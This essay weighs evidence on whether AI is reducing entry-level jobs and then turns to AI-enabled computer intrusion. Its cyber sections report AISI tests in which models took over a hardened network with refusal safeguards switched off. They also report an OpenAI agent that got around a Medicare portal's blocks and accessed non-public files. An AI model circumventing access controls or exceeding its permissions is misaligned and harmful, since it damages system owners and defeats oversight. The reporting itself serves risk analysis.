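If AI were closing off entry-level jobs, more new graduates might be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

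Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out anyone who hasn't looked for work in the past four weeks, so the researchers also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

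Graduates are nonetheless having a hard time. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.7% in June, compared with 4.1% for all workers. But their position had been getting worse for years. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that their unemployment rate was already higher than other workers' before the pandemic.

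The Budget Lab at Yale University looks at the whole economy. Its first analysis tracked the share of workers in each occupation over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. The lab found a broadly stable labour market. Its update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

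Other national figures are similar. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 in the least exposed.

### How both findings can be true

| | Stanford study | Fairlie and Wu | Yale Budget Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Number of people employed | Share of people unemployed | Occupational mix, employment and unemployment |
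| Group | Ages 22 to 25, by occupation | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | All workers |
| Comparison | June 2026 with November 2022 | Summer 2026 with earlier summers | Before and after ChatGPT |
| Result | 19% gap | No significant rise | No clear link with AI |

The Yale result is the easiest to reconcile. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. If they were exactly 10%, those in exposed occupations would be 5.7% of all workers, and an 11% fall among them would reduce total employment by about 0.6%. Older workers in the same occupations increased over the same period, so the occupational mix would hardly change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't find general displacement either.

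The unemployment rate can also miss a fall in employment in exposed occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, though not in an exposed occupation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, finds signs of this. Among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. An average for all graduates dilutes any effect on this group. But the study in the Russian report found that, after ChatGPT appeared, graduates of more exposed courses found their first jobs sooner and earned more in them, so the evidence on pay conflicts.

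The baseline also matters, because a gap that has widened gradually since 2022 was already partly present in the summers of 2024 and 2025. Comparing 2026 with those years shows only how much the gap has grown since then.

Finally, surveys can miss modest changes. If a survey reaches 1,500 recent graduates each summer and 7% are unemployed, chance alone could make the rates in two summers differ by up to about 1.8 percentage points. In the example of 1,000 young workers, total employment fell by 2% over more than three years, so even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the rise in any one summer would be too small to detect reliably. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but it does little to rule out a slow decline.

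### Germany, France and Canada

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Germany, the ifo Institute compared 140 occupations. *Ifo*, a news agency article on the institute's new indicator, reports that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. This is close to the American pattern, but the 14% should be compared with the 11% fall in the ADP data, not the 19% gap, because it doesn't include growth elsewhere. The institute says that an ageing population, longer education and remote work may also have contributed. As recently as February 2026, the German government had said that it could not confirm the American trend in Germany, according to heise online's *Federal Government*.

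The credit insurer Coface and a research observatory found that in France, each additional 10 percentage points of AI exposure was associated with 12.4% lower growth in job vacancies since 2022, comparing occupations in the same sector. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports similar figures for Germany (10.8%) and Sweden (10.2%). In France the shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for beginners' jobs. The apparent conflict with the Stanford study may arise because vacancies measure hiring, while the Stanford figures count everyone employed. If companies hire fewer experienced people but keep the ones they have, vacancies fall long before employment does.

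Canada doesn't fit the pattern. Statistics Canada compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. Proportionally, the rate fell almost three times as much in the less exposed jobs. Hiring also fell in jobs that involve a lot of programming, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but this may be because companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

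If AI were the only cause, entry-level employment in Canada should look more like that in the United States, since Canadian companies can use the same models. Local conditions also matter, and the Canadian researchers mention tariffs and rapid population growth. Entry-level work exposed to AI has probably declined in the United States and Germany, but it is unknown how much of the decline AI caused.

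### Amodei's forecast and others

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since it runs to May 2030, but payroll data allow a rough check on whether these jobs are disappearing fast enough for it to come true.

The gap grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would grow by 17 points in the remaining 47 months and reach about 36%. To reach 50%, it would have to grow about 1.8 times as fast. This calculation favors the forecast, because it treats the whole gap as lost jobs and attributes all of it to AI. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen by only 11% in three and a half years. Amodei's forecast therefore requires a substantial acceleration. That is possible, because the length of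 task that AI can complete has been growing quickly.

Shorter-term forecasts have done worse. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no such spike. They also note that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", which is too strong in the other direction, given what has happened to young workers in exposed occupations.

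Announced job cuts are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* reports that American employers cited AI in 116,175 announced cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total and more than twice as many as in all of 2025. But an employer that cites AI may also be cutting costs or reorganising. Altman has said that some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*. These counts also leave out reductions in hiring.

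### How long earlier technologies took

Employment usually responds slowly to a new technology. *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026), a report on Yale's first analysis, notes that computers and the internet took years to spread and change how people organised their work. The Budget Lab considers 33 months a short time for judging a large technological change.

Young people have often been the first to turn away from a threatened trade. Hindustan Times' *Youngsters are AI-proofing their future careers* gives the example of American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. The number of young people entering the trade fell by a third in the 1910s, as motor lorries spread, but total employment collapsed only in the 1920s. When machines began to threaten hand bootmaking in Victorian Britain, young men almost entirely stopped taking it up.

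Slow turnover explains much of the delay. Suppose a trade has 1,000 workers, and 25 retire and 25 join each year. If hiring falls by a third, the trade loses about 8 workers a year, or 8% in a decade. Even if nobody joins, three quarters of the workers remain after ten years. A fall in entry-level hiring can therefore be an early sign of a much larger decline, and the totals in Yale's research would be among the last figures to show it.

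The comparison isn't exact, because young people chose not to become teamsters or bootmakers. Choice could also explain some of today's decline. Enrolment in American computer science degrees has fallen by 18% in two years, but most of the missing students would not have graduated yet. If employers were short of young applicants, they would probably be advertising more jobs or raising starting pay. But vacancies in exposed occupations have fallen in France, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear link between exposure and starting pay for young workers.

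The delay also makes employment a weak test of whether AI progress is fundamental. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of fundamental technologies and 95% of incremental ones have no visible effect on total employment after four years. Finding no effect would then raise the odds that AI is incremental by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Large job losses wouldn't show that AI is fundamental either, since the shipping container eliminated many dock jobs without any new scientific idea. As with radiologists, a tool can also transform a job without reducing the number of people who do it, if demand for their work grows enough.

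The payroll data are more informative about how widely one method applies. The gap among young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations and technology firms, and it appears in customer service as well as programming. XCON, by contrast, affected one task at one company. If AI caused much of the gap, one kind of system has begun to affect hiring across many occupations within four years. If general hiring recovers but companies still take on few beginners in exposed jobs, a weak economy will no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

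## Computer intrusion and the ranking of near-term risks

AI can help people break into computer networks, which can cause damage even if no one loses a job. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. As far as outsiders know, these models are improved versions of a familiar kind of system, so the result gives some reason to doubt that incremental progress mainly threatens jobs.

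### The December test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network modelled on that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design.

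Each model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research section. It had no human help and no internet access. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks.

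| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that succeeded 75% of the time would have about a 3% chance of twelve successes in a row.

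The best result in April was much weaker. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended network, which AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the December network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

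### How far the result carries over to real companies

Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Automated protective software ran on the network, but no security staff watched for alarms. AISI also turned off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A setup mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of those services. AISI described this starting point as "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is therefore much better evidence of what a model can do after getting a foothold than of whether it can get one.

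The lack of defenders may matter most, since a median run of 15 hours would give a competent security team a lot of time to notice something. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

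But plenty of organisations have no such team, and the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. AISI regards its findings as a minimum, because the model could do better with a larger budget or a person steering it.

Safeguards make misuse harder but don't prevent it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of tricks for obtaining forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, so the true chance could be much lower.

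Neither protection works for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open models trail the leading models by four to six months, and expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027. That date is an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned in an earlier comparison that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

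### How small steps make harm cheap

Progress looks less sudden in a second evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used 226 challenges of varying difficulty, based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). On AISI's network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. Both results can be accurate because taking over a network counts as a success only if the whole sequence of steps works.

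The April test had 32 steps. If they were all equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need to succeed on 96.3% of steps to finish 3 runs in 10, and on 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. Improving by about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of successful attacks. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can try again, but a small improvement per step would still lead to a much larger increase in successful attacks.

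Cost has thresholds too. An attack is worth attempting for money if

(chance of success) × (value of what the attacker gains) > (cost of the attempt)

If a criminal has to pay a specialist $20,000 for an attempt with a 20% chance of success, the attempt makes sense only if the victim has more than $100,000 worth stealing. If an attempt costs $168 and has the same chance of success, that threshold drops to $840, so even very small firms become worth attacking. If the cost had instead halved every year from $20,000, it would be $156 after seven years. No single year would stand out, but each would add a new group of potential victims. Hanson's argument that deep learning is worth its cost only on the largest problems therefore fails here for the same reason as in ordinary office work.

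AISI's own costs already vary widely by model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long run on the April type of test costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 for roughly half the price.

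Operators of factories and power plants describe a similar change. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 44% named devices reachable from the internet as an initial entry point into industrial networks, up from 33% a year earlier. Operators used to consider obscure devices fairly safe because nobody was likely to find them, but automated scanning now does. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) quotes the finding that the entry points were "largely the same ones from last year", while the speed and scale of attacks had changed. Respondents can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, so the survey is only moderate evidence, but it is consistent with AI making existing crimes easier to commit rather than creating new ones.

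### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test of the company's models, an OpenAI agent tried to get figures on public spending on medicines from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend.

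OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of its agents' past behaviour. It told the Australian government by writing to a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government's systems had not detected the breach.

The direct damage was small. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By comparison, a 2024 attack on an Australian prescription service exposed the data of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor.

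People draw different lessons from it. One is that the government had left an outdated system on the internet, and a minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Another is that an ordinary research question was enough to lead the agent to start a break-in, whereas hackers usually want money, secrets or attention. If routine work can lead to break-ins, their number could grow with the number of agents in use, even if the number of criminals stays the same.

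Other cases support the second lesson. A security company executive writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. He sells protection against such incidents, and his own count of more than 80 is hard to check. A newer portal might have stopped this agent, but an agent that tries to get around refusals will eventually find another weak site.

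Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of AI breaches. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he also plans a regulator able to impose large penalties. It says OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the OpenAI breach broke no existing law.

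### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool, according to a November 2026 Futurism report on Binance's investigation.

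In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal disputed that the theft was an AI attack. He argued that the only new element was the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance itself, and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI. If he is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI has made attackers more skilful, but better evidence that a company can create a new weakness by giving an AI tool access to its systems.

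Other companies may be doing the same. In the SANS survey, 26% of the AI systems in regular use at industrial sites could send data or commands back to the equipment's controls, and respondents didn't know whether another 26% could. An attacker who took over such a system might push a temperature or pressure beyond what the machinery can safely handle. This risk grows as companies adopt AI, and would keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving.

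### What experts worry about most

Three well-known researchers debated the risks at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* reports that Geoffrey Hinton worried about both employment and AI that acts on its own. He expected demand for health care to grow enough to protect the jobs of doctors and nurses, but he did not expect demand for call centres to grow enough to protect jobs there. He thought AI would be smarter than people at everything within 20 years, and probably sooner.

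Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research group, thought many of these fears were overstated. He said his marketing coordinators were taking on broader work, not losing their jobs. Fei-Fei Li, the creator of ImageNet, described AI as a tool that automates some of the tasks in a job and makes others more valuable. She wanted "science, not science fiction" in the debate. Ng and Li hold something close to the incremental view, but neither concludes from it that mass unemployment is the main danger, and both are fairly relaxed about jobs. Ng's staff are weak evidence for this optimism, since one employer can expand people's roles while others hire fewer beginners.

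The economist Anton Korinek, who recently joined Anthropic's economic research team, expects much more than incremental change and raised the greatest worry about work. He told the same conference that if machines could reproduce labour, growth would accelerate but workers' share of the economy would probably fall. By his reasoning, a more radical advance would pose a greater threat to paid work in general.

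In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years. He put the chance of autonomous AI becoming a major problem within 200 years below 1 in 100. He considered cybercrime, cyberterrorism and insecure internet-connected devices far more urgent. He also named fake news and autonomous weapons as concerns, but did not mention unemployment. He thought a machine with only "very limited intelligence" could be dangerous if somebody built or used it maliciously.

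Davis was right to put computer security near the top. His low estimate of the risk from autonomous AI looks less well supported. He said he would reconsider if AI made startling progress in understanding, or if some systems turned out to pursue purposes of their own. Programs can now answer questions about stories and films, abilities he had given as examples of impressive progress. It is less clear that the Medicare breach meets the second condition, because the agent was still trying to finish the task it had been given. The breach fits another danger he listed and already considered very large, AI that does the wrong thing because it is poorly designed.

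The fullest case for the incremental view is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks come from people and institutions using it for their own ends. Job losses in particular occupations are one of these risks, along with inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and damage to the press.

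In a guide to the essay later that year, they stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. They then wrote an article with several of the forecasters behind AI 2027, who expect far faster change. Both groups agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if it could soon do nearly everything people can.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that programs for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can use them first. A competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA provides some evidence for this. AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, at about $152 per repair, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. AISI's median break-in cost a similar amount, $168, but the two costs aren't directly comparable, because an attacker needs only one route into a network, while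 a defender has to close every route and then install the repairs. AI may well favour careful defenders in the long run and still be very bad for organisations that take months to install an update.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with contributions from more than 100 experts, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, which include effects on jobs. It doesn't choose a single main risk. It found that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The report appeared in February, two months before Mythos Preview, so its assessment of cyberattacks came before the biggest improvements of the year.

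### Does incremental progress mean mainly a jobs problem?

The argument has three steps. AI is improving gradually with known methods, so it will behave like earlier automation. The main harm from earlier automation was job loss. Therefore, job loss is AI's main near-term danger.

The first step is mistaken because how a technology improves is a separate question from what people can do with it. Hacking and bookkeeping are both done on a computer, and the same general improvement in following long sequences of steps helps with both. Gradual progress doesn't limit a model's abilities to paid occupations.

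The second step leaves out too much history. Cars improved gradually for more than a century. Motor lorries put the drivers of horse-drawn wagons out of work, but few people would call that the main harm from motor vehicles, since road crashes kill over a million people a year by World Health Organization estimates.

Conversely, a fundamental advance need not cause rapid job losses. The atomic bomb did not, and electric power changed work only slowly. The economic historian Paul David notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first commercial power stations. They could not have changed factory employment much by then. Anyone using job figures to judge whether electricity mattered would have been wrong for a generation.

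A weaker version of the argument, that gradual progress should give people some warning and time to adapt, is more reasonable. That warning is valuable when the steps come slowly. In computer security, though, models took less than eight months to go from finishing an easy network in three attempts out of ten to finishing a hard one every time. AISI spent five of those months building a test that its staff expected to last much longer. Even if each step is incremental, whether defenders have time to adapt depends on how quickly the steps follow one another.

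### Four meanings of "mainly"

Suppose the next five years could bring either a long decline in entry-level jobs or one major attack on essential services. The numbers here are invented to show how the ranking works:

| | Fewer entry-level jobs | Attack on essential services |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 60% | 5% |
| People affected | 1 million | 5 million |
| Average loss per person | $20,000 | $10,000 |
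| Total loss if it happens | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Chance × total loss | $12 billion | $2.5 billion |

Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the main risk, depending on what they take "mainly" to mean. The risk to jobs is the most likely and has the largest expected loss. The attack would affect the most people and do the most total damage. If cheaper attacks raised its chance from 5% to above 24%, it would also have the largest expected loss.

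Changes at work probably affect the most people, since language models can already do some of the tasks in many occupations, but most of those people keep their jobs. Data breaches can also affect a large part of a country's population, though most victims lose little. As far as anyone has found, the Medicare breach exposed no patient's records.

Job loss ranks lower when the risks are ordered by severity. Losing a job can do lasting damage, but governments can pay benefits and people can often find other work. An attack that shut down a hospital or a power grid could kill people. If Hinton is right about AI that outperforms people at everything, losing control of it would be worse still.

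**Likelihood.** The ranking depends on how severe a harm is being considered. Some effect on hiring and more computer break-ins are both very likely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. A catastrophic attack is much less likely than a modest fall in hiring or another ordinary breach, though nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability.

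On timing, computer intrusion has the strongest claim to rank first. Employers are slow to reorganise work, but an attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available, without retraining staff or winning over customers. If open models do match Astra in 2027, companies will have months to prepare, while Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs runs until 2030.
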